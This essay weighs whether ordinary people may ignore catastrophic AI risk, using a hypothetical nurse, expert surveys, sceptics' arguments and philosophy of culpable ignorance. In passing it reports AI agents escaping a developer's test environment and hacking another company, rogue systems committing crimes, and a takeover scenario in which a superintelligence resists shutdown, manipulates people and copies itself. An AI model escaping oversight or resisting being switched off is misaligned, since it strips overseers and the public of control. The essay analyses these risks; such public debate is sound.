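# Can Ordinary People Ignore the Risks of Advanced AI, and What Do They Owe?

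## The question, the positions and the terms

Advanced AI means AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, including work on AI itself. Some researchers, and some of the companies that build these systems, believe that they carry a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance of harm ranging from millions of deaths to human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Very few people have any say in how companies build AI, but the harm, if it came, would reach nearly everyone. The ethical question is whether people who have heard of the danger, but have no special power over it, may ignore it. Philosophers have long debated similar questions about climate change and voting, and many of their arguments apply here.

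An imaginary nurse in Ohio is 40, lives in a household of four, has $80,000 in a retirement fund and three free hours a week, and uses a chatbot at work. She has no technical skill and holds no office. She has read that AI may end in catastrophe, and she wonders whether she may ignore the risk. Her free time comes to 156 hours a year, a little under four working weeks, so she can give something, but not much. She also doesn't know whom to believe. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, the journalist Jesse Singal writes that it is exceptionally hard now for the average person to follow the field, with some smart people taking the danger seriously and others calling it hysterical nonsense.

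Events in 2026 made her question more pressing. In July a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment at the developer OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face told it. In September *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down. Amodei granted that the July attack hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he feared what a more capable swarm might do and thought AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. On 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model until at least January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). The same day OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman,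 who run the company, proposed limits on how capable "superintelligence" (AI far beyond the best human minds) should become relative to people. Hornstein writes in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that statements like these have alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington to the possible risks.

Few people make the decisions about advanced AI. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours estimates that only a few thousand technical experts know how to pursue superintelligence. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports that Altman himself warned in September about power concentrating in a single person or company. Critics of the industry go further: in her conversation with Hedges, *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, the historian Jill Lepore objects to corporations running a risky technology without public oversight.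 The Berkeley statistician Will Fithian wants democratic government to set the agenda instead of the companies, according to Common Dreams.

### Three meanings of "reasonable"

When someone tells the nurse that she can reasonably ignore AI risk, they could mean that ignoring it is *prudent* because it serves her and her family's interests. They could mean that the *evidence justifies* ignoring it, because what she knows, or could easily find out, supports the belief that no catastrophe is coming. Or they could mean that ignoring it is *morally permitted*, so she does nothing wrong. People shift between these senses in conversation, but the claim may be true in some of them and not others.

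Suppose the danger is large and she knows it. She could spend her three hours writing to Congress, sleeping, or being with her family. The letters would certainly take up the time, and they have only a minute chance of changing what happens to her household. Ignoring the risk is then prudent, even though the evidence gives her good reason to be alarmed. The same reasoning applies to learning about the risk in the first place. Economists use the term "rational ignorance" for not learning about a public question because one's knowledge is very unlikely to change the result.

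A belief can also be well supported by the evidence and still be imprudent to rely on. The nurse has excellent grounds for believing that her house will not burn down this year, but she would be foolish to cancel her fire insurance. Likewise, a well-founded belief that AI will probably not cause a catastrophe is a poor reason to give the possibility no thought. But it matters how small the chance is. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, told the political scientist Yascha Mounk that existential risk from AI is "a made-up risk", roughly comparable to aliens landing tomorrow. If Kaplan is right, the risk is too remote to insure against, so the comparison with fire insurance fails and the nurse can stop worrying about extinction.

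The nurse could not necessarily stop thinking about AI. The writer Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, denies that OpenAI and Anthropic can create superintelligence but, as his title indicates, thinks the attempt can still do harm. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, quoted in Common Dreams, sees no risk that superintelligence is coming and thinks the danger lies with the people who control the technology. Both dismiss the particular catastrophe that worries the nurse, but neither would advise her to ignore AI.

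Prudence and morality can conflict on her own ward. If she notices a faulty infusion pump beside a patient who is not hers, it would be wrong to walk past. But it would be prudent, because reporting the pump would take up half her break and bring her nothing, and nobody would ever learn that she had seen it.

The evidence matters far more to the moral question than to the prudential one. If a catastrophe were as remote as Kaplan thinks, most of the case for a duty to help prevent it would disappear. Ignoring the danger suits the nurse, but that would cancel a duty only if the duty demanded too much of her. So someone can defend her by saying "it won't do you any good to worry" without also accepting "it isn't going to happen", and vice versa.

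### Three positions

One position, based on an argument from scale, is that no one may disengage because AI's effects will be so large and will reach everyone. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and essayist, comes close to this in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Humanity’s Flight 93 Moment* (2026). He wants the average American voter, and the representatives who work for that voter, to take control away from the AI companies at once. Hoel excuses earlier inaction because for years nobody could tell whether the claims about AI would hold up, and he admits that he got several important things wrong himself. He thinks the events of the summer have ended that excuse. His model is the passengers of Flight 93, who took a vote and then fought the hijackers on 11 September 2001. The obvious difficulty with the comparison is that the passengers were a few dozen people within reach of the cockpit, where each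 pair of hands might matter. The nurse is one voter among many millions, so the passengers' vote fits her case much better than their assault does.

Others regard personal adaptation as the realistic response: she should change her own work, skills, savings or investments and leave AI's course to other people. The economist Tyler Cowen gave an early version of the advice about work in *Average Is Over* (2013), where he urged people to build skills that complement intelligent machines. Cowen was writing about wages, so his advice is a complete answer for the nurse only if she owes nothing beyond looking after her household, and that claim needs a separate argument. The position is attractive because she controls her training and her $80,000 and will see the results of how she uses them. But it suits a future in which AI disrupts her job or her savings much better than one in which it kills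 her, because savings would be useless after human extinction.

The middle position is that people with little power have limited but real duties. On this view, the nurse need not give up her job or her savings, but she must do something. 80,000 Hours comes near this position in a guide for people who feel powerless and cannot work on AI full time. It suggests, among other things, that they talk candidly to friends and family and contact their elected representatives, and it asks them to pick one action and start this week. But this is advice about useful ways to help, and a reader could accept all of it and still think that helping is generous rather than required. Someone who believes in limited duties has to argue that helping is required as well as useful, and say where the limit falls.

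### The collective action problem

80,000 Hours claims that each person has a modest effect but that the public together can have an enormous one, probably larger than the AI companies' effect. If so, the nurse faces a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if enough people acted, but each person would lose more than they gain from their own action.

A calculation with invented amounts shows the structure. Suppose that a million people, including the nurse, could each give one week's three free hours to pressing for safer AI, and that each values those hours at $100. Suppose each contribution produces $1,000 worth of extra safety in total, spread evenly over the million. Each person then gets a tenth of a cent from every contribution, whoever makes it.

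| Who acts | Cost to each person who acts | Gain to each of the million | Net result for the nurse |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody | none | $0 | $0 |
| Only the nurse | $100 | $0.001 | −$99.999 |
| Everyone except the nurse | $100 | $999.999 | +$999.999 |
| Everyone | $100 | $1,000 | +$900 |

The nurse is $99.999 better off doing nothing, whether nobody else acts or everybody else does. The other 999,999 people can reason the same way, and if they all do, each ends up with $0 when they could have had $900. Contributors come out ahead only if more than 100,000 people take part, and none of them can bring that about alone.

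Her contribution is still worthwhile for the group, because $100 of her time produces $1,000 of safety. All but a tenth of a cent of that benefit goes to other people, so what is prudent for her may differ from what is moral. The table also assumes that every contribution adds the same small amount. Political outcomes often depend on thresholds instead, since a bill either passes or fails. In those cases, it is more tempting to accept the no-difference argument, which holds that a person has no duty to act because the outcome will be the same whatever they do.

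This may not be the public's situation. 80,000 Hours reports that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue is not yet extremely important to them. We would expect roughly this result if people were waiting for each other, but also if most of them were only mildly worried. Some people also reject the figures in the third column. Kaplan, for example, would presumably put the gain from preventing extinction close to zero. Slowing AI down would also delay its benefits, which may be large. Amodei, who favours slowing, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Someone who stays at home because she thinks the campaign is mistaken is disagreeing with the campaigners rather than leaving the work to them.

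The developers have a collective action problem of their own. Lotz notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts a company at a competitive disadvantage. According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI wants shared standards partly so that more cautious companies do not fall behind. The handful of firms involved can watch each other and negotiate directly, but ordinary people are too numerous to do this without a union, a party or a government.

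### Responsibility for the past and for the future

"Responsible" has two meanings that matter for the nurse. Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what has already happened. Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to help bring about or prevent a future outcome. *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025) defines the forward-looking kind more strictly, as the obligation to see to it that a particular state of affairs comes about. Hedlund and Persson had in mind experts with influence over AI. The looser definition better fits a person who can only help.

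The nurse bears no blame for the July attack on Hugging Face, but she could still have some responsibility to respond to the risks of AI. People can have a duty to deal with problems they didn't cause. When a patient's heart stops, for example, she has to start resuscitation even though she did nothing to cause the arrest. That duty comes from her job, which gives her no similar duty concerning AI. Whether something else could give her one is an open question.

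The two kinds of responsibility are connected, because a person who neglects a duty can be blamed for it, and a person who has caused damage usually has a duty to repair it. Hoel uses both kinds when he excuses voters for having done nothing so far and insists that they act now. If he is right that they must act now, the nurse's excuse for doing nothing over the past five years will not apply to the next five.

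A duty to prevent something also presupposes that people's choices can affect it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) holds that the size of the risk from AI depends heavily on the choices of those who build it and of the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei has a company to defend, but even if he is right, his claim is about developers and whole societies, and does not show that the nurse can change anything.

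Most philosophers accept some version of the principle that "ought implies can", which says that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. The nurse cannot prevent an AI catastrophe, so she has no duty to prevent one. But she can write a letter, vote, talk to her colleagues or give some money, so the principle does not rule out a duty to do any of these.

What she is able to do can also change. If an evening's reading would teach her enough to write a sensible letter, she can hardly claim that ignorance makes her unable to write one. Sometimes other people owe her the means to act. A hospital would be treating her unfairly if it held her responsible for infections on her ward but gave her no authority over the cleaning. Likewise, a government or company that asks the public to share responsibility for AI owes the public information and some real influence.

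The principle does not work in reverse. The nurse could give all $80,000 in her retirement fund to a group that campaigns for safer AI, but being able to do so does not make it her duty, because the cost to her and the other three people in her household also counts.

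## How much a person should find out before deciding

### The case for not looking

The nurse could spend this week's three free hours reading about AI, but if the argument for rational ignorance is right, she would be wasting them. In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs pointed out that someone who reads up on tariffs uses up their own time and then lives under the same tariffs as everyone else. He therefore expected most voters to stay ignorant about most public questions, and he thought this was rational.

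Suppose, using invented figures, that three hours are worth $100 to the nurse, that good AI policy would be worth $1 million to her household, and that her reading has a one in ten million chance of bringing that policy about (the real chance depends partly on how close the elections are where she lives). Her household's expected gain is ten cents, so spending the evening reading leaves her $99.90 worse off.

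Downs's theory predicts that voters will have no opinion on tariffs, yet real voters often have strong and mistaken ones. Bryan Caplan tried to explain this in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) with what he called "rational irrationality". People enjoy some beliefs because they are comforting or flattering, and they indulge those beliefs when being wrong does them little harm. A man who is wrong about his brakes will soon be hurt by the mistake, but a mistake about trade policy does him almost no harm.

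The same reasoning applies to AI. Understanding the risk takes a lot of work, and nothing the nurse does afterwards is likely to change how companies build these systems. It therefore makes very little difference to her whether her belief about the danger is true. What she believes can then depend on whether it comforts her, whether it fits her politics and whether her friends would think her clever or unhinged. A shareholder in a chip company has a slight financial reason to think AI safe, which is enough to sway him when he has no competing incentive. Even an engineer at an AI company may treat his own contribution to the danger as zero when his salary is large. On this argument, most people would be sensible to leave the subject alone.

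This conclusion is only about prudence, so the nurse could accept it and still be doing something wrong. The ten cents also covers only her own household. If she cares about strangers, as most people do to some extent, it leaves out most of what she cares about. The argument also doesn't apply to her private decisions. Learning about AI and nursing jobs could change whether she retrains, so she has a self-interested reason to read about wages even if she has none to read about extinction.

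### When ignorance is blameworthy

Ignorance often excuses people. If a manufacturer contaminates a batch of drugs and a nurse gives one to a patient, nobody blames her unless the hospital had sent a warning that she didn't read. Holly Smith's "Culpable Ignorance" (1983) discusses a similar case. A doctor neglects his medical journal, never learns that too much oxygen can damage premature babies' eyes, and injures a baby by giving it too much. Smith calls the neglect a "benighting act" and asks whether we may blame the doctor for the injury or only for the neglect.

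Gideon Rosen thought that blame of this kind is much harder to establish than it looks. In "Culpability and Ignorance" (2003), he argued that we can blame someone who does wrong out of ignorance only if the ignorance is her own fault. It is her fault only if she earlier neglected a duty to inform herself. But she may have neglected that duty out of ignorance too, and then we have to ask whether that earlier ignorance was her fault. Rosen argued that she is to blame only if we eventually reach a moment when she knew what she ought to do and did something else, and such moments are hard to identify.

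Suppose the nurse thinks "I ought to find out about this" and then watches television every evening for a year. She seems to meet Rosen's condition, though she wouldn't if she had honestly taken the warnings for advertising. Oddly, on Rosen's view, having wondered about AI leaves her more open to blame than a colleague who never thought about it. William FitzPatrick replied to Rosen in 2008 that ignorance can be blameworthy when it comes from laziness or arrogance, even if the person never knowingly did wrong. Rosen was writing about backward-looking responsibility, so the nurse could have a duty to look into AI even if it would be unfair to blame her for neglecting it.

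Alexander Guerrero answered Rosen with a principle of caution in "Don't Know, Don't Kill" (2007). Under this principle, someone who knows that she doesn't know whether a creature matters morally should not kill it, unless she believes that something important requires her to. Guerrero's related claim about inquiry fits the nurse better, because she isn't about to kill anything. He held that how carefully a person must investigate depends on what she will use her belief to justify. A nurse has to check a dose of morphine more carefully than the lunch menu. If she decides that AI is harmless, she will use that belief to justify doing nothing about a possible danger to everyone, so the stakes are high. But her doing nothing probably changes very little, which is a reason to require less investigation from her.

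Nobody can calculate from this exactly how long a person should spend finding out. A few hours seems about right, though people who give great weight to tiny chances of preventing vast harm would ask for more. The nurse can no longer claim she hasn't heard of the problem. Ten hours would take about 6% of her free time this year.

### What the experts estimate

In those hours she will often see the figure 10%. It comes mainly from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest round to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. It asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The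 median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The most worried researchers pulled the mean up to 18.3%. According to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less, and a quarter answered 25% or more.

These are opinions about something that has never happened, and only 10% of the people invited took part. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the figures are too high. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues checked the 2023 round for this bias in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader complains that critics underrate its method. But nobody can fully know the views of people who didn't reply. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because they now publish less. Although AI Impacts published the results only in September 2026, the researchers answered in December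 2024, long before the July attack on Hugging Face.

The researchers' forecasts also depend heavily on how the question is worded. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. Since such a small change in the question moved their answer by 56 years, their estimates of extinction can't be precise either. Portfolio also describes a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That is compatible with the extinction estimates, since someone can put the risk at 10% and still worry more about deepfakes.

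The Forecasting Research Institute, in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, asked a narrower question in May and June 2026. Its panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the world's population died within five years. The panel gave separate answers for a world in which AI remains a capable assistant and one in which, by 2030, it matches or surpasses the best people at intellectual and physical tasks. These are the median expert's answers:

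| AI progress to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The last figure matches the AI Impacts median only by coincidence. It applies only if progress is rapid, and it leaves out a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Other studies use a far lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 272 experts, counts a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic. The nurse should check what each percentage refers to before comparing them.

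The one researcher poll from after the July attack is small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Even so, nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

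Individual experts differ even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01%, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. In more recent statements collected in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on making AI behave as people intend, put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there were no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, warned in September of a "meaningful risk" of losing control very soon, without giving a number.

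The nurse might also ask the chatbot she uses at work, and it would probably answer 10% too. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and nine in ten fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models probably picked up the figure from published polls in their training data, so the chatbot's answer adds almost nothing to what she learned from the survey.

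### The sceptics' best arguments

She should consider the case against worrying fairly before settling on any of these numbers. A contributor to the online magazine Persuasion, answering Andrea Miotti's call for a treaty to ban superintelligence, disputes three assumptions behind the fear. The first is that intelligence is a single measurable quantity on which machines can overtake us. The contributor thinks it is more like beauty or virtue, and points out that a program can pass the bar exam without being competent to practise law. That is a good reason to distrust test scores, but the danger depends on what AI systems can do. A system that outdid people at hacking, planning and persuasion would be dangerous whether or not we called it intelligent.

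The contributor also denies that AI can go on improving itself without limit, arguing that programs have translated and rewritten other programs for decades and that almost every real process eventually levels off. AI's improvement probably will level off, but it could do so far above human ability, just as the speed of passenger aircraft levelled off far above that of any bird.

The third assumption, which the contributor calls preposterous, is that AI systems will develop goals of their own and decide to exterminate humanity. People who fear a catastrophe usually reply that it doesn't require malice, because a system pursuing almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources, and people might be in its way.

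The Persuasion contributor also makes a simpler argument, that the prediction becomes much more plausible if we replace "destroy humanity" with "save humanity". AI might help people develop vaccines or deal with an approaching asteroid. The nurse should take this seriously before campaigning for a ban, because people could die as a result of one. The argument is a weaker reason to expect no catastrophe, since a technology can be both very useful and very dangerous.

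Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, accept that a hostile superintelligence is possible but suspect that people worry about it too much because it is "charismatic". The *Terminator* films made a murderous computer famous, while climate change looks to many people in rich countries like unpleasant weather. The psychologist Elke Weber holds that people have a "finite pool of worry", and if so, worrying about AI leaves less worry for other dangers. Agar and Vilaça say that fresh evidence about a threat justifies more worry, but outside influences such as a well-made film don't.

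The nurse can use this distinction by asking herself what she would think if she had never seen such a film. But Agar and Vilaça explicitly decline to estimate how likely the threat is, and a good film can be about a real danger. *Contagion*, a film about a global pandemic, was a hit nine years before Covid. By Agar and Vilaça's standard, the July attack is new evidence. They also suggest that people doing important and time-consuming work, as a nurse does, might be excused for leaving a problem like climate change to others, as long as enough others are worrying about it.

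*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out three more arguments premise by premise and finds all of them inadequate. The paper is not a neutral source, because Risto Uuk, a co-author, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023. But its reasoning is easy enough for the nurse to check.

Some critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as bias and misinformation, because it attracts investment, lets executives dominate the debate and turns politicians' attention to the future. One reply is that attention to one risk need not reduce attention to another. California's governor, for example, signed several bills on deepfakes and fake content in the same month he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Another reply is that the complaint is about the effects of discussing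 the danger, so the danger could be real even if the complaint is entirely correct.

A second argument is that AI can threaten humanity's existence only through human failings, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation. We have reason to correct these failings anyway, so we needn't devote much effort to scenarios in which AI takes over. Swoboda and colleagues answer that we may have to study those scenarios to learn which failings matter most. They add that if every possible accident counts as a human failing, the first premise becomes true but useless.

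The remaining argument is more hopeful. Before a superintelligence could destroy us, people would have to build it, give it resources, automate the economy, let it near weapons and fail to switch it off. They could stop at any of these points. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the computers off, though he has since become more worried himself. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could hack, manipulate people and copy itself, so the only promising moment to stop is before anyone builds it, and competition pushes companies to keep going. A sceptic can fairly object that this assumes a machine with almost unlimited skill. OpenAI did not notice its own agents' attack in July, which counts against Schmidt's argument that people would see the danger. But Swoboda and colleagues' point about competition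 relied on no leading company having joined the pause proposed in 2023, and Anthropic has now delayed a training run by itself, which weakens that point.

### Deciding whom to trust

The nurse can follow these exchanges but can't settle them, so at some point she has to rely on other people's judgement. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed what a layperson can look at when experts disagree: how well each side answers the other, how many other experts agree, their credentials, their interests and their past record. The number of experts who agree is informative only if they reached their views at least partly independently, so fifty columnists who quote the AI Impacts survey should count as one source.

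Commercial interests are hard to interpret here because they could lead people to exaggerate the risks or to play them down. The magazine New Humanist notes that Amodei puts the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25% while running a company worth many billions of dollars. LeCun, who thinks an asteroid strike is likelier, was then chief AI scientist at Meta. Warnings may advertise how powerful a product is, but tobacco and energy companies usually played their risks down. The nurse should therefore give little weight to company heads' warnings or reassurances. Commentators can have commercial ties too. An AI company, Mechanize, sponsored Hanania's essay about which experts to trust. People who gave something up to speak are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton left Google partly so that he could criticise it freely, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying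 that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Their sacrifices are evidence that they are sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

Nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions. The closest thing is the researchers' forecast of when machines will outdo people at every task, which moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. The researchers have mostly moved their forecasts earlier, so their previous dates may well have been too late, but the nurse can learn little from this about whether the machines will be dangerous.

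Hanania observes that outsiders can usually trust a consensus among experts, but that there isn't one here. Half of the surveyed researchers gave answers between 1% and 25%, and unless the nurse has special evidence, she should adopt roughly that range as her own view instead of picking the expert she likes best. LeCun and Yampolskiy are both outside the range. She can take their views as a warning that it may be wrong, but neither gives her a reason to discard it.

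### When to stop reading

More reading won't narrow that range much, because people who have studied the subject for years still disagree. So the nurse can't wait until she is certain. She should stop reading when learning more would no longer change what she does.

Suppose a person provisionally plans to spend 20 hours this year on AI, writing letters and going to a few meetings. Each hour of reading takes an hour she could spend on something else. It is worthwhile if the chance that it changes her plan, multiplied by the 20 hours at stake, is more than one hour, which means the chance must be more than 5%. Before each batch of reading, she makes an honest guess at that chance.

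| Reading | Hours | Chance of changing her plan | Expected hours put to better use | Worthwhile? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Expert surveys | 2 | 30% | 6 | Yes |
| Sceptics and the replies to them | 3 | 20% | 4 | Yes |
| Experts' interests and records | 2 | 10% | 2 | Only just |
| More estimates of the risk | 3 | 2% | 0.4 | No |
| Which actions are useful | 3 | 40% | 8 | Yes |

The guesses are invented, but the pattern is realistic. After seven hours she stops asking how large the risk is. She may have lowered her estimate from 10% to 4% by then, but she would write the same letters at 4%. She skips the fourth batch and spends the last three of her ten hours finding out which actions are useful. Then she writes the first letter.

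This calculation favors reading because it assumes the old plan would have wasted all 20 hours. The answer also depends on how many hours the plan takes. Someone about to put 500 hours into AI safety should keep reading as long as each hour of reading has at least a 0.2% chance of changing her mind.

The nurse should be willing to reopen the question later. Before she stops reading about it, she can write down what would make her start again, such as another AI attack that killed people or a new survey in which the median researcher put the risk below 0.1%. She can then ignore most AI news.

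### How an inquiry goes wrong

A common mistake is to trust a single source. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of the AI Impacts question before the speakers began. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the researchers in 2023. People who choose to attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already. Someone who met only them would think humanity had about an even chance of surviving, while someone who read only the Persuasion essay would think the whole subject was a fantasy. The nurse may be making this mistake if all her reasons come from one person or survey, or if she can't state the other side's best argument in words they would accept.

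Reading can also take the place of acting. It feels like doing something about AI, so it is easy to continue. A person is reading instead of acting if her estimate of the risk keeps changing while her plan stays the same, for example if she keeps putting off a letter until she has read one more report. If she can't name a finding that would change what she does, she has read enough.

The last failure is to take other people's calm as evidence that nothing is wrong. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where people were filling in a questionnaire. When people were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% when two of the experimenters' assistants sat with them and ignored it.

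The nurse's colleagues may be calmer in the break room than in private. In October 2025 YouGov asked 1,770 American adults about AI, and SmarterArticles reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In September 2026 the polling company Public First questioned more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. These polls are no better evidence about the danger than her colleagues' calm is. If Caplan is right, most people lose nothing by being wrong about AI, so they have little reason to check either their fear or their calm. When the nurse catches herself thinking "if this were serious, everyone would be doing something", she should remember that her colleagues may be drawing the same conclusion from her own calm.

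## Whether the size of the stakes creates a personal duty

People who warn about AI often add that too much is at stake for anyone to stand aside. This is the argument from scale, and it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Advanced AI could do vast harm, up to human extinction.
2. The harm would reach everyone.
3. It may be irreversible.
4. People can still affect whether it happens.
5. So no one may disengage.

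The first premise explains why even a modest chance of catastrophe deserves attention, and the second gives everyone a selfish reason to want to prevent it. People usually deal with a new technology by waiting for accidents and then writing rules. Car makers, for example, added seat belts after many people had died without them. The third premise rules out this approach because nobody could learn from an extinction.

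The fourth premise establishes at most that someone must act. "People" in that premise means people collectively, including governments and companies, but the conclusion is about each individual. To show that the nurse has a duty, the argument must add either that her own contribution could matter enough or that she has to join in even if it couldn't.

If a fire threatened everyone in a hospital, someone would have to fight it, but a patient on crutches wouldn't necessarily have to. He might have to shout a warning or keep out of the stairwell, because he can do these things and they would help. The size of the fire affects how much effort he should put into them, but it can't give him a duty to fight the fire.

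### Who the advocates think must act

Most recent advocates address governments or humanity in general. The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon's resignation message, which called AI more dangerous than any other human activity, drew over 150 million views and prompted a surge of demands for regulation. According to Common Dreams, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexander Wang, wrote that what humanity does over the next year would matter greatly. Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari replied that Congress couldn't wait until 2027. The former Canadian MP Charlie Angus, in *THE ALARM BELLS ARE RINGING*, comes closer to addressing someone like the nurse. He calls this an "all-hands-on-deck political moment" and has urged his readers to write to Canada's AI minister.

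Chatonsky (2026), in *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, puts the most weight on irreversibility. Chatonsky, a company director who invests in AI, grants that climate change is the better-understood danger. But he thinks a loss of control over AI would be harder to undo than even severe climate change, and he calls the world's neglect of it a moral choice we are making collectively, by inaction. He proposes a United Nations scientific panel on AI, reporting perhaps every six months. That is a sensible thing to ask of governments, but it gives the nurse little guidance about her own duty, because a group can choose badly without every member having done wrong, and nobody has asked her to support or reject a panel.

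Erik Hoel addresses the average American voter in an essay he wrote in The Intrinsic Perspective on the 25th anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He compares voters to the passengers on Flight 93, though he admits that he isn't fully comfortable with the comparison. He thinks distant events have put ordinary people in both groups in a situation they can hardly comprehend, with very little time to decide.

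He compares the uncertainty that excused voters until this summer to the fog of war, and it misled him too. After using GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, he decided such systems were bad writers and thinkers, and worried more about art and education than extinction. He also repeatedly expected progress to stall, but each time the companies found a way to continue it. Then, he writes, AI solved several of the greatest open problems in mathematics, rogue systems committed at least 20 felonies, and companies began training models whose "thinking" people can't read.

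This is a good account of when ignorance excuses inaction, but the risks are still less clear than Hoel implies. The events of the summer are strong evidence that AI systems are capable and sometimes escape control, but weaker evidence that they would exterminate anyone. Hoel partly concedes this. He notes that mathematics and coding are unusually easy to train for because programs can check the answers, and he says he may become more sceptical again. But he replies that nobody can be certain enough to relax. He recalls that the physicist Arthur Compton said he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had exceeded three in a million.

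Hoel also has an argument that doesn't depend on anyone dying. He admires the passengers for insisting on deciding their own fate, and he fears that superintelligence would take that freedom from our children. He quotes Thomas Paine's demand that every generation be free to act for itself. The argument suits voters well, since people can only practice self-government together. But people usually think of a share in government as a right, and a person may leave many of her rights unused.

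The passengers were few enough for one more person's help to matter, and their situation differed from the nurse's in other ways too. They had learned by telephone what hijackers had done with other planes, whereas the nurse has estimates ranging from 1% to 25%. They were almost certain to die if they stayed in their seats, so they had little to lose by resisting, and no police officer or court could reach them in time. The nurse has a household to support and can write to a working legislature. Hoel's comparison therefore supports asking her to take part in a common decision, which requires little of her, but not to behave as though the outcome depended on her.

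Häggström (2025) offers a less dramatic comparison in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. You are in a taxi with two close relatives when a drawbridge starts to rise, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse, and it would plainly be wrong to ignore the question, because your answer decides whether he jumps. AI companies haven't asked the people they put at risk. Häggström doesn't think everyone should have a veto, since that would stop almost every large project, but he thinks the companies need democratic consent from well-informed voters in elections fought largely over AI risk. If he is right, the companies are wronging the nurse. That gives her a complaint, and perhaps a part to play in such an election, but people don't have to pursue every complaint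 they have.

### Counting only people now alive

The stakes can be enormous even if we count only people alive today. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* uses American regulators' ordinary methods to calculate what preventing such deaths is worth.

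Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that they expect to cost the United States less than $400 billion. They assume it would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that would save 181,500 lives on average.

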